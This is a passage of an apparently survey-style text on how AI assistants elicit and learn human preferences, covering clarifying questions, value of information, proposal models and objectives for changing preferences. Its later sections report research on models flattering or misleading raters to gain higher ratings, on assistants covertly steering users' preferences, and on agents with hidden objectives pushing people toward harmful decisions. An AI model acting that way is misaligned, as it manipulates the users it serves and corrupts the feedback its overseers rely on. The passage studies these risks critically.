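$$\text{EIG}(q)=H(\theta)-\mathbb{E}_y\big[H(\theta\mid y,q)\big]$$

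The *value of information* is instead the expected improvement in reward. If $R(a;\theta)$ is the reward for taking action $a$ on behalf of someone with parameters θ, then

$$\text{VoI}(q)=\mathbb{E}_y\Big[\max_a\mathbb{E}[R(a;\theta)\mid y,q]\Big]-\max_a\mathbb{E}[R(a;\theta)]$$

and the question is worth asking if this exceeds its cost. The threshold of 0.4 in the first cake example was a value of information.

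Suppose a customer is equally likely to be making chocolate cake, vanilla cake, bread or an omelette, and the assistant has to decide whether to heat the oven. Every dish except the omelette needs it. The right decision earns 1 and the wrong one loses 1.

| Question | Information gain | Expected reward afterwards | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.5 | – |
| "Is it a cake?" | 1 bit | 0.5 | 0 |
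| "Is it an omelette?" | 0.81 bits | 1 | 0.5 |

If the answer to the first question is yes, the assistant heats the oven, as it would have done without asking. If the answer is no, bread and omelette are equally likely, so its expected reward is 0 whatever it does. The first question therefore has no value for this decision, even though it removes more uncertainty.

Information gain is a better guide when the assistant will eventually need to know the exact recipe. Starting with "Is it a cake?" always identifies the recipe in two questions, while asking about one recipe at a time takes 2.25 on average. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) points out that a question can be valuable only because of the questions it makes possible. REVOIR misses this value because it looks only one question ahead.

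### Questions that people can answer

These figures assume correct answers. "Does the recipe need more than two eggs?" might also split the four recipes two and two, but a customer who hasn't checked the recipe could easily get it wrong. To allow for this, information gain can be rewritten as

$$\text{EIG}(q)=H(y\mid q)-\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H(y\mid\theta,q)\big]$$

The first term is the assistant's uncertainty about what the person will answer. The second is how unpredictable the answer would still be if the assistant knew the goal. If customers get the egg question wrong a quarter of the time, the two terms are 1 and 0.81 bits, so the question yields 0.19 bits. For "Is it an omelette?", which everyone can answer, the terms are 0.81 and 0, so it yields 0.81 bits. Asking the egg question four times would yield less than asking about the omelette once, even if the errors were independent.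 The egg question, which splits the possibilities evenly, is better only if customers get it wrong less than about 3% of the time.

*Asking Easy Questions* applies this formula to comparisons between robot movements. Sadigh and colleagues had earlier used *volume removal*, which selects the comparison whose answer is expected to remove the most probability from the possible goals. After an answer, each goal keeps a share of its probability equal to the chance that someone with that goal would give that answer. The table applies both measures to the four recipes.

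| Question | Volume removed | Information gain |
|---|---|---|
| Two identical options | 50% | 0 bits |
| Even split, a quarter of answers wrong | 50% | 0.19 bits |
| Even split, no wrong answers | 50% | 1 bit |
| One recipe against the rest, no wrong answers | 37.5% | 0.81 bits |

Bıyık and colleagues proved that a question with two identical options always gets the highest possible score on volume removal. The method had worked in practice only because the search for the best question usually ended on a different one. Even then, the questions could be nearly impossible to answer. If a robot has to learn how fast to reach for a plate, and any speed up to 10 metres per second is equally likely, volume removal leads it to ask whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second.

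They compared the two methods with 15 people in two simulations and 12 people with a real robot. Each person answered 15 questions from each method, in random order. Participants found the information-gain questions easier in all three settings (p < 0.005), and in the simulations they also preferred the movements the robot learned from their answers to those questions (p < 0.05). The researchers had first asked everyone to rank the features, to encourage consistent answers, so people in ordinary use may make more mistakes.

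The robot stops asking when no question's information gain justifies the time it takes to answer. The designer must therefore set how many seconds of a person's time one bit is worth, but no single rate is right for every question. In the oven example, a bit about cakes is worth nothing, while 0.81 bits about omelettes are worth half a point.

### Proposals that people can check

Many assistants suggest an edit and wait for the person to accept or reject it. A programmer who rejects a rewrite of an entire program may dislike it, or may not have an hour to check it. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, include both reasons in their human model:

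$$P(\text{accept})=\frac{1}{1+\exp\big(-\kappa\,[\Delta V-\rho\,g(d)]\big)}$$

Here $\Delta V$ is how much more the person values the proposed version than the current one, and $d$ is the distance between the two versions. The function $g$ converts distance into the effort of checking, ρ is how strongly that effort counts against the proposal, and κ corresponds to β. Without the effort term, this is the Boltzmann model for two options.

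An assistant can't tell from a single rejection whether ρ is high or $\Delta V$ is low, so the size of its proposals affects what it can learn. In an example from the paper, κ is 1, ρ is 0.5, the effort is $d^2$, and each unit of distance adds 1 to the value. The last column gives the *Fisher information* about ρ, which measures how sensitive the response is to small changes in ρ.

| Distance | Chance of acceptance | Information about ρ |
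|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 0.2 |
| 2 | 50% | 4.0 |
| 3 | 18% | 12.1 |
| 4 | 2% | 4.5 |

The response to a small edit hardly depends on ρ, and almost everyone rejects a huge one, so an assistant learns little from either. The most informative proposal is at a distance of just over 3, where the person would reject it about five times in six. Zhu and colleagues prove that the most informative proposal is always more likely to be rejected than accepted, provided that the effort of checking an edit eventually outgrows its added value as edits get larger. An assistant that suggests only what it expects the person to accept will therefore be slow to learn how large a change they can handle.

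Their algorithm, PROSE-PLAN, keeps a probability for each combination of preference, ρ and κ on a grid. For each possible first proposal, it computes how each of the two responses would change its belief and which second proposal would then be best. It opens with the proposal that has the highest expected final value.

In the main test, designs were points on a small map where a short shared corridor led to four branches. The simulated person wanted to reach the end of one branch, and the assistant could make five proposals. When the penalty for checking was high, PROSE-PLAN got the person there in 51.5% of 200 runs. An assistant that used the same human model but looked only one step ahead succeeded in 21.5%, and one that knew the person's parameters succeeded in 99%. When the penalty was lower, PROSE-PLAN had no advantage over the simpler methods.

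A second test allowed only two proposals. PROSE-PLAN succeeded 81.5% of the time, compared with 55.5% for a planner that also looked two steps ahead but assumed it would learn nothing from the first response. That assumption is the opposite of QMDP's mistake. The average final value rose only from 4.54 to 4.73, because the wrong goal was worth 4 and the right one 5.

The simulated people in both tests followed exactly the response model that the assistant assumed. Real programmers may find a one-line change to a shared function harder to check than a long change to a self-contained one. Zhu and colleagues say that assistants will need to learn measures of this effort for each kind of task.

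### Hesitation and inconsistency

People can also report how sure they are. In the method of Peng, Chen and Driggs-Campbell (2025), in *Towards Uncertainty Unification*, a person chooses between two options and gives one of four levels of confidence. The robot models the reward as a Gaussian process. This is where structure enters the prior, because the process assumes that similar options have similar rewards, so a comparison of two room temperatures is also evidence about nearby ones. The probability of choosing A over B at confidence level $l$ is

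$$\Phi\left(\frac{R(A)-R(B)}{u_l}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and $u_l$ is larger for less confident answers. If A is better by 1, this gives 98% when $u_l$ is 0.5 and 69% when it is 2, so a hesitant answer changes the robot's estimate less. A calibration step sets $u_l$ for each user, since people mean different things by "confident". The stated confidence also adjusts the robot's own uncertainty about the reward, so the method combines the person's doubts with the robot's. The paper reports significantly more accurate predictions than three alternatives in three simulated tasks, and better ratings from users.

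Under the formula, a hesitant choice of A still fits best with A being far better than B, although the person probably hesitated because the two were close. Bıyık and colleagues instead let people press an "About Equal" button. With their settings, someone is about 4.6 times as likely to press it when the two rewards are equal as when they differ by 3, so pressing it is direct evidence of a small difference.

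The assistant's uncertainty can have different causes too. Suppose a home assistant estimates a 60% chance that a user wants the blinds closed. If 60% of people always want them closed and the rest never do, asking "Do you usually want them closed?" yields 0.97 bits of information. If everyone wants them closed on 60% of afternoons, the same question yields no information. The assistant could instead ask about this afternoon, or close the blinds and let the user reopen them. Unlike a single probability of 60%, a hierarchical prior distinguishes these cases.

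In *Vision*, a position paper without experiments, An, Xuan and colleagues (2026) argue that home assistants should choose between acting, asking and waiting based on the source of their uncertainty. An assistant that relies mainly on other people's data should ask about the user's general preference. One that has seen the user's choices vary over a long period should stop looking for a fixed preference. If the uncertainty comes from a faulty sensor, waiting for another reading may be better than interrupting anyone.

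### Language models as interviewers

All these methods choose among questions or proposals that a designer has defined, but a language model can write its own. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, had GPT-4 interview people for up to five minutes about which articles they would read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, or which email addresses a website should accept. Each interview used either open-ended questions, yes-or-no questions, or examples that GPT-4 made up for the person to judge. GPT-4 then used the transcript to predict the person's answers to new cases. Other participants wrote a paragraph about their preferences or, for the articles, labelled existing examples.

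In a test with 388 participants, every kind of interview led to significantly better predictions than no information for articles and bread, but for email addresses only the interviews using made-up examples did. The interviews had a modest advantage over written paragraphs, beating them in six of ten comparisons, or seven of ten on a measure that also rewarded speed. Yes-or-no questions did better than paragraphs in all three domains. People found the interviews no more demanding than writing.

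Questions can bring out preferences that people miss when they write down what they want. One participant wrote a paragraph stating that addresses should end in .com or .co.uk, but later accepted one ending in .edu. People may also form preferences while answering questions, although in this study the interviews did not noticeably shift their later judgments.

The prior in these interviews is whatever GPT-4 learned in training about which tastes go together. It is structured, since a model trained on text about tennis fans can predict what else they might read. But nobody can inspect this prior or check whether the next question is the most informative one.

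Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, divided the work between a language model and an explicit Bayesian one. Their system, OPEN, has five steps:

1. GPT-4 lists ten features that might matter, such as whether an article discusses science, and ranks them by importance.
2. The ranking sets the prior. Every feature's weight starts with an average of zero, but the weights of higher-ranked features can vary more.
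3. The Bayesian model considers pairs of options with two features each, and picks the pair with the highest expected information gain. There are 990 such pairs.
4. GPT-4 turns the chosen pair into an ordinary question with two example articles.
5. The Bayesian model updates its belief about the weights, and steps 3 to 5 repeat.

About 40 people tried each version of the system and then chose one real news article from each of 15 pairs. When the Bayesian model made the predictions, OPEN's questions led to better ones than comparisons GPT-4 chose by itself. The Bayesian model also improved more than GPT-4 did when both learned from the same answers. People did much worse when they had to interpret the lists of features themselves, so GPT-4's wording was useful too. When GPT-4 interviewed people without the Bayesian model, some complained of repetition, and one felt it had "its own 'agenda'".

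The measure was improvement since the start of the interview, which may favour OPEN over GPT-4's own predictions. OPEN's weights all average zero at the start, so its first predictions are random, while GPT-4's first predictions may already be reasonable for what most people read. The comparison between questions avoids this problem because both versions start from the same prior.

OPEN's prior has less structure than GPT-4's because it draws each weight independently. Before the user answers any questions, a taste for science is no evidence of a taste for technology. Assuming independence can distort the choice of questions. Among the 100 cake customers from the first section, learning that someone wants no dairy reduces the information in a question about eggs from 0.97 to 0.81 bits. An assistant that treated the two preferences as independent would still rate the question at 0.97 bits.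 GPT-4 may well be able to predict one preference from the other, but OPEN uses it only to produce a list and a ranking.

Later work differs in how it divides the task between the Bayesian model and the language model. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) keeps an explicit Bayesian method for choosing what to ask users the system knows nothing about. *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) distils a Bayesian agent into a language model by training the language model to reproduce the agent's behaviour. Any structure in the agent's prior is then preserved only if the language model's weights encode it.

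REVOIR takes its structure from the intents that its language model proposes and, in the cooking tests, from other users' preferences. Some versions update the parts of an intent independently, which simplifies the calculation but loses evidence that one part gives about another. REVOIR calculates the value of acting and of talking, whereas GOOD has a language model choose between them. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues chose value of information over information gain because a question can have high information gain without being relevant to the task. Their reward also varies continuously, so the assistant may do well without knowing the exact intent, just as it could heat the oven without knowing the recipe.

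### Do language models ask without such methods?

Most people use a language model without a Bayesian model to choose its questions. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested how 15 models, from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest at the time, handled requests that arrived in pieces. They took complete instructions for six tasks, including writing code and database queries, and split each into parts. GPT-4o-mini played the user, giving the general request first and then at most one further part per turn. The models received no hint that details were missing.

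In one problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60, but two melt every 15 minutes. A model that answers before it has the melting rate will get three hours. The correct answer is five, because eight snowballs melt each hour, leaving a net gain of 12.

Average performance fell from 90% when the models received the whole instruction at once to about 65% when it came in pieces. (The abstract gives the average drop as 39% and a figure caption gives 35%, but neither matches these averages.) Performance dropped even in two-turn conversations. The best results for each task fell only slightly, but the gap between the best and worst results grew considerably. The models often guessed the missing details, offered a complete solution too early, and kept relying on it after new information contradicted it. The scoring was lenient toward early guesses, since a conversation ended as soon as any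 attempt was correct but continued after a wrong one.

*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) disputes the explanation. It argues that making an early assumption and offering a tentative answer is not simply a mistake, and that the simulated users were unusually passive. They supplied the next detail without telling the model its assumption was wrong. Rewriting the users' messages to clarify their intent recovered much of the lost performance for several models.

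This is a fair objection to treating every early answer as a failure. If correcting a draft takes a user no more effort than answering a question and reveals as much, drafting first is at least as good as asking, since the draft is sometimes right. When simulated users could correct it, REVOIR asked fewer questions for the same reason. But a model still fails if it keeps to its first answer after receiving the missing details. Real users may also fail to notice a wrong assumption, especially in code they can't easily check. Laban and colleagues acknowledge that their conversations do not represent real ones, but they think the true losses are probably larger, because their users always supplied every detail in the end.

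The models in that study are now at least 17 months old, so its numbers are a poor guide to current ones. Greater reasoning ability may not solve the problem by itself, because a model asked for a cake can't deduce an allergy that the user hasn't mentioned. In September 2026, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues reported that ordinary reasoning agents asked for fewer clarifications as their reasoning effort increased. They tested the agents on CondAmbigQA, a set of 2,000 ambiguous questions, and ADAPT, which contains household tasks with hidden preferences. The agents were also worse than REVOIR at judging when a question would help, which suggests that they weren't asking less simply because the extra reasoning had resolved the ambiguity.

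Other recent work separates the decision to ask from the ability to phrase a question. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (2026) evaluates how language models reason about preferences that leave the right action undetermined. *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents* (2026) simulates how models' preferences for particular kinds of information shape a series of questions. The simulation leaves out wording and conversation, so any differences between models come from the information they seek.

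### The incentive to guess

The way developers train assistants may explain part of this behaviour. Suppose a request fits four recipes equally well and a rater scores single replies from 0 to 10. The rater knows which recipe the customer wanted, and gives 10 to a complete reply for that recipe and 2 to one for any other. A clarifying question gets 3, because it is polite but leaves the work undone. A guess then averages

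$$0.25\times10+0.75\times2=4$$

so training on these scores favours guessing. If the rater instead scored whole conversations and took off 1 for each question, asking which recipe and then getting it right would score 9. A rater who doesn't know what the customer wanted makes the problem worse, because any plausible guess may then look like a perfect reply.

In an assistance game, rating single replies amounts to setting the discount factor γ to 0. A question lowers the reward at the current step and its whole benefit comes later, so it can never be worth asking. Standard tests have a similar bias against asking. Laban and colleagues note that developers mostly evaluate models on complete instructions in a single message, where asking has no benefit.

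The natural remedy is to reward a question for what it leads to. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* describes an existing method that runs simulated conversations and selects some for training, favouring those after which the model would be likely to produce the reply of an "oracle" that knows what the user wants. A question that brings out the right detail makes that reply more likely, so the model learns to ask it even though it accomplishes nothing by itself. Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization, covered in the discussion of planning, similarly divides a conversation's final reward among its turns.

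Training a model to ask questions doesn't guarantee that it will ask well. In REVOIR's cooking tests, which used ADAPT, the model fine-tuned to ask questions did worse than REVOIR despite asking far more of them. It also did worse than a baseline that always asked, which scored only about six points below REVOIR.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues identify two assumptions that limit most fine-tuning methods of this kind: questions carry a fixed penalty, and the conversation ends once the assistant commits to an answer. A model trained this way never learns that one user would happily answer five questions while another would rather correct a draft. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* addresses the first assumption by training assistants on the value of information within the effort each user chooses to spend. Simulated users make such training affordable, but they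 don't get tired or annoyed unless they are designed to, so researchers still have to observe real people to learn how much of a burden a question is.

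## What if the preference is formed or changed during the interaction?

Even a well-chosen question is useful only if the person has an answer. Suppose someone asks for hiking boots under $150, compares a few pairs, and then asks for a wide fit. The assistant's record of the conversation could be the same in four different cases:

- **Revealing:** they always wanted a wide fit but hadn't mentioned it.
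- **Learning:** wide boots always suited them, but they found this out only when they tried a narrow pair and it pinched.
- **Constructing:** they had no view on width until they had to choose between two similar pairs. With other boots to compare, they might have settled on weight instead.
- **Being changed:** they preferred a narrow fit until the assistant talked them out of it.

A person's preferences, θ, are fixed both when they are revealing them and when they are still learning them, but a person who is learning is unsure of θ. When someone constructs a preference, part of θ has no value until they need one. When the assistant changes someone's preferences, its actions are among the causes of θ, and earlier evidence may be out of date. These cases differ mainly in what would have happened if the person had seen other options or used another assistant, which a record of one conversation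 doesn't show.

Simulated shoppers often only reveal existing preferences, rather than forming or changing them during the conversation. In *RealWorldShop* (2026), the assistant must find out the hidden part of each shopper's written profile through conversation. *AcCoRD* (2026) adds "triggered" preferences about unusual options that a shopper would be unlikely to think of unprompted. In both, the designers decide what the shopper wants before the conversation starts.

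### Preferences that depend on the question

Slovic (1995), in *The construction of preference*, argued that people often construct their preferences while someone is eliciting them. His evidence was that people often rank options differently when asked questions that should produce the same ranking. Psychologists call this a *preference reversal*. In the most-studied kind, people choose one of two gambles but put a higher price on the other.

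Suppose one lottery ticket has a 90% chance of paying $10 and another has a 10% chance of paying $90, so each pays $9 on average. A person might take the safer ticket when choosing between them, but when asked for selling prices, want $8 for the safer ticket and $12 for the long shot.

An assistant that believed both answers could lose the person money. If the person owned the long shot, the assistant would swap it for the safer ticket, sell that ticket for $8, and buy the long shot back for $12, leaving the person with the original ticket and $4 less.

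Random error doesn't explain preference reversals that consistently go in the same direction. The person may have a stable preference that pricing distorts, in which case a better human model could correct for the distortion. Or each question may produce its own ranking, with neither being the real one. Slovic asks in what sense preferences exist if the ranking depends on the procedure. Chajewska and colleagues faced the same problem when different ways of asking gave different utilities for the same patient.

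People can have some stable preferences even if others reverse. For example, nobody needs to construct a preference for $10 over $5. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews research in which people came to value an option more after choosing it, mostly when their initial preferences were weak or uncertain. Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues (2008) repeat earlier researchers' comparison of preferences to architecture rather than archaeology, meaning that people build their preferences rather than uncover them. This description fits a user who asks an assistant to help choose their first hiking boots better than it fits a user who needs to avoid nuts because of an allergy.

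### Helping someone who is still learning

*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies a person who has a fixed preference but must discover it by experience. A *multi-armed bandit* is a repeated choice among options with unknown average rewards. In the paper's version, the person asks for an option, and the assistant delivers either that option or another. The person then sees the reward, but the assistant sees only the requests.

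Suppose a listener would enjoy 80% of jazz tracks and 40% of folk tracks. They follow a rule called *win-stay-lose-shift*, asking for the same genre after a track they liked and the other genre after one they didn't. On their own, they never settle on jazz, however long they listen. They spend three quarters of their time on it and enjoy 70% of all the tracks they hear.

The rule is a poor way for the listener to learn what they like, but it makes their reactions clear to the assistant. After the assistant plays folk, the listener asks for folk again if they liked it and for jazz if they didn't. The assistant can therefore work out every reward and use the best known method for deciding what to try next. Chan and colleagues prove that, when each reward is either 0 or 1, an assistant can do as well with this listener as an ideal learner who sees the rewards directly.

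An assistant that assumes the person already knows what they like can make things worse. A listener who hears one dull jazz track may go on asking for folk, and an assistant that always plays the most requested genre will never correct the mistake. A better assistant also plays the other genres occasionally, but less and less often. Chan and colleagues prove that this strategy eventually finds the best option if the person most often asks for whatever has been best on average so far.

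They also trained assistants for simulated people who made 50 choices among four options. The table shows how much each assistant changed the total reward compared with no help.

| How the person learns | Assistant has the right model | Assistant assumes the person already knows |
|---|---|---|
| Usually picks the best option so far | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Picks each option as often as it seems likely to be best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
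| Favours options that might turn out well | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Near-optimal learning | −0.71 | −1.50 |

The near-optimal learner had little to gain, and the assistant's training was only approximate. In a variant where the assistant had to either choose an option itself or let the person choose, it learned to first try every option on the person's behalf, then watch what they chose, and finally keep to the option they seemed to like. The assistant that assumed the person already knew what they liked skipped the step of trying every option.

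The tests used only simulated people who followed simple rules. Real listeners may also tire of a genre, which would change their preference as well as their knowledge of it.

*Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) found that a learner can reveal more about their preferences than an expert. In its simplest example, one action usually gives an apple and the other usually gives a banana. If the outcome is instead completely random, an expert has no reason to favour either action, so their choices reveal nothing. A learner who wants apples will tend to repeat whichever action has just produced one, which reveals their preference.

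By watching a learner, an observer could even distinguish rewards that differ only by potential shaping, which lead an expert to the same Boltzmann choices. But Giles and Chan gave the observer the learner's starting estimates and update rule, which nobody has for a real person. Experts were also more informative when they made few mistakes or when actions had predictable effects.

In a grid with 25 possible rewards, an observer that mistook a learner for an expert assigned the true reward a probability barely above the initial 4%, even after seeing 181 routes. Mistakes about the details of the learning rule mattered less. For one learner, the probability reached at least 20% across most of the range of settings the observer could assume. Early routes misled the observer most, which supports the common practice of letting people rehearse before recording their demonstrations.

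### Features that people haven't thought about

The listener at least knows that jazz and folk exist. A first-time hiker may never have heard of *lug depth*, the depth of the tread on a boot's sole, and can't say how much they want. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, built a user model called CoPref for this problem. It divides a product's features into three kinds, according to what a person needs before they can form a preference:

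- **Search features**, such as price, need only a question.
- **Experience features** need examples, because people know what they like when they see it.
- **Credence features**, such as the choice between two technical fabrics, need an explanation.

The same feature can be of different kinds for different people. In a study of 25 people choosing a sweater, every participant asked for examples or an explanation of at least one of ten features. They stated a preference 85% of the time after getting examples and 75% of the time after getting an explanation. The researchers counted any written preference, so the study doesn't show whether these preferences would have lasted or affected a real purchase.

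The CoShop benchmark uses clothes, films and books. The assistant has up to five turns of conversation before it recommends five items. The simulated user then picks one, judging only by the features they have formed preferences about. The assistant and user succeed if this is the target item, which a real person had bought or rated highly.

The highest accuracy was 56%, which GPT-5.2 reached on clothes. GPT-4.1 mini did best on films, at 46%, and on books, at 20%. GPT-5.2 often ended conversations early, so its 56% is not the accuracy after five full turns.

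| Condition | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, all preferences given at the start | 94.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, CoPref users | 27.6% |
| GPT-5.2, users who can answer any question | 57.0% |
| GPT-5.2, CoPref users | 27.7% |

The models had a summary of the three kinds of feature, yet none offered technical explanations. They mostly asked questions and showed examples, and the examples often repeated features the user already cared about. Replacing the models' descriptions with complete lists of features raised GPT-4.1 mini's average accuracy from 36% to 46%. The gain would probably be smaller with real shoppers, because a CoPref user can form dozens of preferences from one message, while a person who has to read 80 facts about a film will skip most of them.

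The way Saracay and colleagues assigned features to the three kinds also raises doubts, because they used past purchases rather than evidence of what each person knew. As a result, an author's name is a credence feature for all 100 readers, even though most people don't need a technical explanation to know whether they want another book by the same author.

CoShop also covers less of preference construction than its name for these users suggests. The target item fixes every preferred value in advance, and the assistant only "unlocks" them, so in the terms used above, its users are revealing or learning their preferences. If an assistant persuaded someone to want a different pair of boots and the person was delighted with them, CoShop would count it as a failure and could not distinguish it from manipulation.

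### Moods that change the weights

Some changes are temporary and have an obvious cause. A passenger who is happy to let one car merge may want to block the next after being cut off. *Active Learning of Reward Dynamics from Hierarchical Queries* (Basu, Bıyık and colleagues, 2019) represents this with several *modes*, each with its own weights on driving features. A second set of weights describes how events on the road move a person between modes.

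Suppose a passenger gives distance from other cars a weight of 0.8 and speed a weight of 0.2 when calm, but 0.3 and 0.7 when impatient. A method that assumes fixed weights treats the difference as noise and may estimate weights near the average, 0.55 and 0.45, which describe neither mood well. A model with two modes, one for each mood, predicts the passenger's next mood using the Boltzmann model with β = 1, where a mode's value is how useful it would have been in the situation that just occurred. If another car cut in and impatience would have been more useful than calm by 1, the passenger has a 73% chance of being impatient next.

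Basu and colleagues used *hierarchical queries* because isolated comparisons don't show what caused a change of mood. The person watches a short drive, chooses between two continuations, and then chooses between two continuations of the one they picked. The second choice can therefore reflect the experience of the first.

The method recovered both sets of driving weights for simulated users with two moods. With ten real people, it learned nearly identical weights for the two modes, whose average rewards differed by only 6% to 12%. The study found no significant effect of mood on ratings, but participants preferred drives based on the learned weights to drives based on altered ones. Basu and colleagues suggest that the simulator may not have been realistic enough to make anyone angry. The study therefore doesn't show whether real passengers need two sets of weights.

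The car's own driving can also affect its passenger's mood, so a car that has learned how moods change could plan to put the passenger in whichever mood is easiest to satisfy.

### Whose values should count?

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study this incentive with a *dynamic reward Markov decision process*. The reward parameters change along with the state, according to

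$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1},\theta_{t+1}\mid s_t,\theta_t,a_t)$$

so the assistant's action $a_t$ can affect what the person values next. Adding θ to the state in this way predicts how the person will change, but it doesn't settle which θ should judge the result.

Suppose a person now values activity A at 1 and activity B at 0.6. If the assistant leaves them alone, they do A every day. If it influences them, they do B, and from the next day they value A at 0.5 and B at 2. By their present values, the assistant should leave them alone, because 1 is more than 0.6. By their later values, it should influence them, because 2 is more than 0.5.

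Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. The table applies them to three days of A or three days of B, on the assumption that the person's values would not change without the assistant.

| Objective | Whose values judge each day | Leave alone | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the person has that day | 3 | 0.6 + 2 + 2 = 4.6 |
| Final reward | Those the person has at the end | 3 | 6 |
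| Initial reward | Those the person had at the start | 3 | 1.8 |
| Natural shifts | Those the person would have had without the assistant | 3 | 1.8 |
| Constrained real-time | Those the person has that day, with influence forbidden | 3 | Not allowed |
| Myopic | Those the person has that day, looking only one day ahead | 1 | 0.6 |
| Privileged | One set that the designer selects | 3 or 1.5 | 1.8 or 6 |
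| ParetoUD | Every set the person could have | 3 and 1.5 | 1.8 and 6: not allowed |

Real-time reward is higher with influence once the plan covers at least two days, since 0.6 + 2 is more than 1 + 1. Recommender systems that maximise clicks over time have a similar objective, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Final reward is higher with influence even over a single day. Carroll and colleagues compare final reward to training language models on people's ratings, because raters judge a response after it has affected them. A model can then get higher ratings by flattering or misleading the rater.

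An assistant that maximises initial reward leaves this person alone, but it can also lock in bad values. If it had met them after the influence, it would have served B every day and resisted any change back. Such an assistant can even push people away from their present values. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man also called Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life. The assistant persuades him to become a poet and keeps him one, however unhappy he is.

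The natural-shifts objective avoids some of this lock-in, but it does not reward helping people improve their values beyond what would have happened anyway. Forbidding all influence would rule out much of what a tutor or therapist does. Myopic planning does not prevent influence that raises reward immediately, as with clickbait. If B were worth 1.2 on the first day, a myopic assistant would choose it even if it made every later day worse. A longer planning horizon would account for those later losses, but it would also make slow influence possible and give it more time to increase reward.

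Carroll and colleagues propose ParetoUD, an objective that allows a policy only if every possible set of values rates it at least as highly as doing nothing. It then selects an allowed policy that no other allowed policy can beat under some values without doing worse under others. If the person in the example initially valued B at 1.1, ParetoUD would allow the influence. Three days of B would score 3.3 by the present values, against 3 for doing nothing, and 6 by the later values, against 1.5. At 0.6 the influence fails by the present values, however much the later ones favour it. The objective is safe but often permits only inaction.

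We can't judge the assistant from the numbers alone. Many people would welcome its help getting through the dull first day if B is playing the cello, but the same assistant looks predatory if B is online gambling. Carroll and colleagues make this point about their own examples, where they assume the assistant already knows every set of values and every effect of its actions, so more data about the person wouldn't resolve the disagreement.

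They acknowledge that their model doesn't let people judge a change in their values directly. Someone might want to learn to love the cello, or never to become a gambler. Asking people about such wishes before the influence begins seems a better guide than either column of scores. This still gives the present person authority over the later one, but only over how their values change.

### Putting limits on influence

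Kanwal and Tran start from the view that influence is unavoidable, so designers should govern it instead of trying to eliminate it. Their proposal, *constructive alignment*, treats preferences as having layers, from momentary wants to lasting values. It estimates a person's well-being over time and lets the assistant improve it only within five limits:

1. **Inner coherence:** the person's wants, goals and values should not come into too much conflict.
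2. **Reflective endorsement:** the person should approve of what happened when they look back.
3. **Bounded influence:** their preferences should not move too far or too fast from a baseline, such as what would have happened without the assistant.
4. **Epistemic integrity:** factual errors behind their preferences should not grow.
5. **Empowerment:** when the assistant is unsure what they want, it should keep their options open.

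Reflective endorsement alone has the same weakness as final reward, because a person who now values B at 2 will approve of having been influenced. It needs the other limits, especially the third. Kanwal and Tran measure influence as the distance between the person's average preferences under the assistant's policy π and under a baseline policy $\pi_0$:

$$\Delta(t)=d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big)$$

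They cap both Δ at every step and its sum. In the example, the values move from (1, 0.6) to (0.5, 2), a straight-line distance of $\sqrt{0.5^2+1.4^2}$, about 1.49. If the change lasts 100 days, the sum reaches 149. A change twice as large that wears off after ten days adds up to about 30. The sum therefore penalises lasting changes, including good ones such as a new love of the cello, more than larger but brief ones.

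Kanwal and Tran intend the cap at each step to limit the speed of change, but it limits only the distance from the baseline, so an assistant could move someone to the limit in one day. Comparing averages also misses influence that is equally likely to push a person in either of two opposite directions. Designers could fix both problems by measuring how far each possible path moves from one day to the next.

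The baseline is harder to choose. If someone is already addicted to gambling, limiting how far an assistant can move them from their expected path protects the addiction. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge this and suggest that the right baseline depends on the setting, so for a tutoring system it might be a human tutor. They leave the distance measure, the limits and the baseline for others to choose, and they report no experiments, so the proposal is better read as a list of decisions a designer must make than as a method.

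### When does helping become manipulating?

An assistant that teaches people which features matter also gains power over what they choose. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues for personalised systems but warns of "preference laundering", in which a system gradually shifts what users want towards its own ends while appearing to serve them. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) cites an experiment in which conversational agents with hidden objectives steered people towards harmful financial and emotional decisions. The agents needed no instructions on tactics.

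One proposed way to judge influence is by its purpose. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026) considers influence potentially acceptable if it serves the user's own goals, is transparent, and leaves room for informed refusal. In an example from *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026), an agent that tells someone to stand up may be helping them if it has noticed a health risk, but exploiting them if it is acting mainly to satisfy an insurer's rules. The words can be identical in both cases, so a test of the conversation alone would miss the difference. The paper concludes that current frameworks can't reliably separate support, persuasion and manipulation.

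This test works well for an insurer's hidden interest, but less well when the person has no settled goal for the assistant to serve. An honest assistant still has to choose whether to explain lug depth or weight first, and the hiker may build a preference around whichever they hear about first. The limit on factual errors doesn't prevent this, because everything the assistant says can be true. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* defines manipulation as covert steering towards a hidden objective. That would cover a shop that explains only the features on which its most profitable boots do well, but not an assistant that happened to steer people in the same direction without such an objective.

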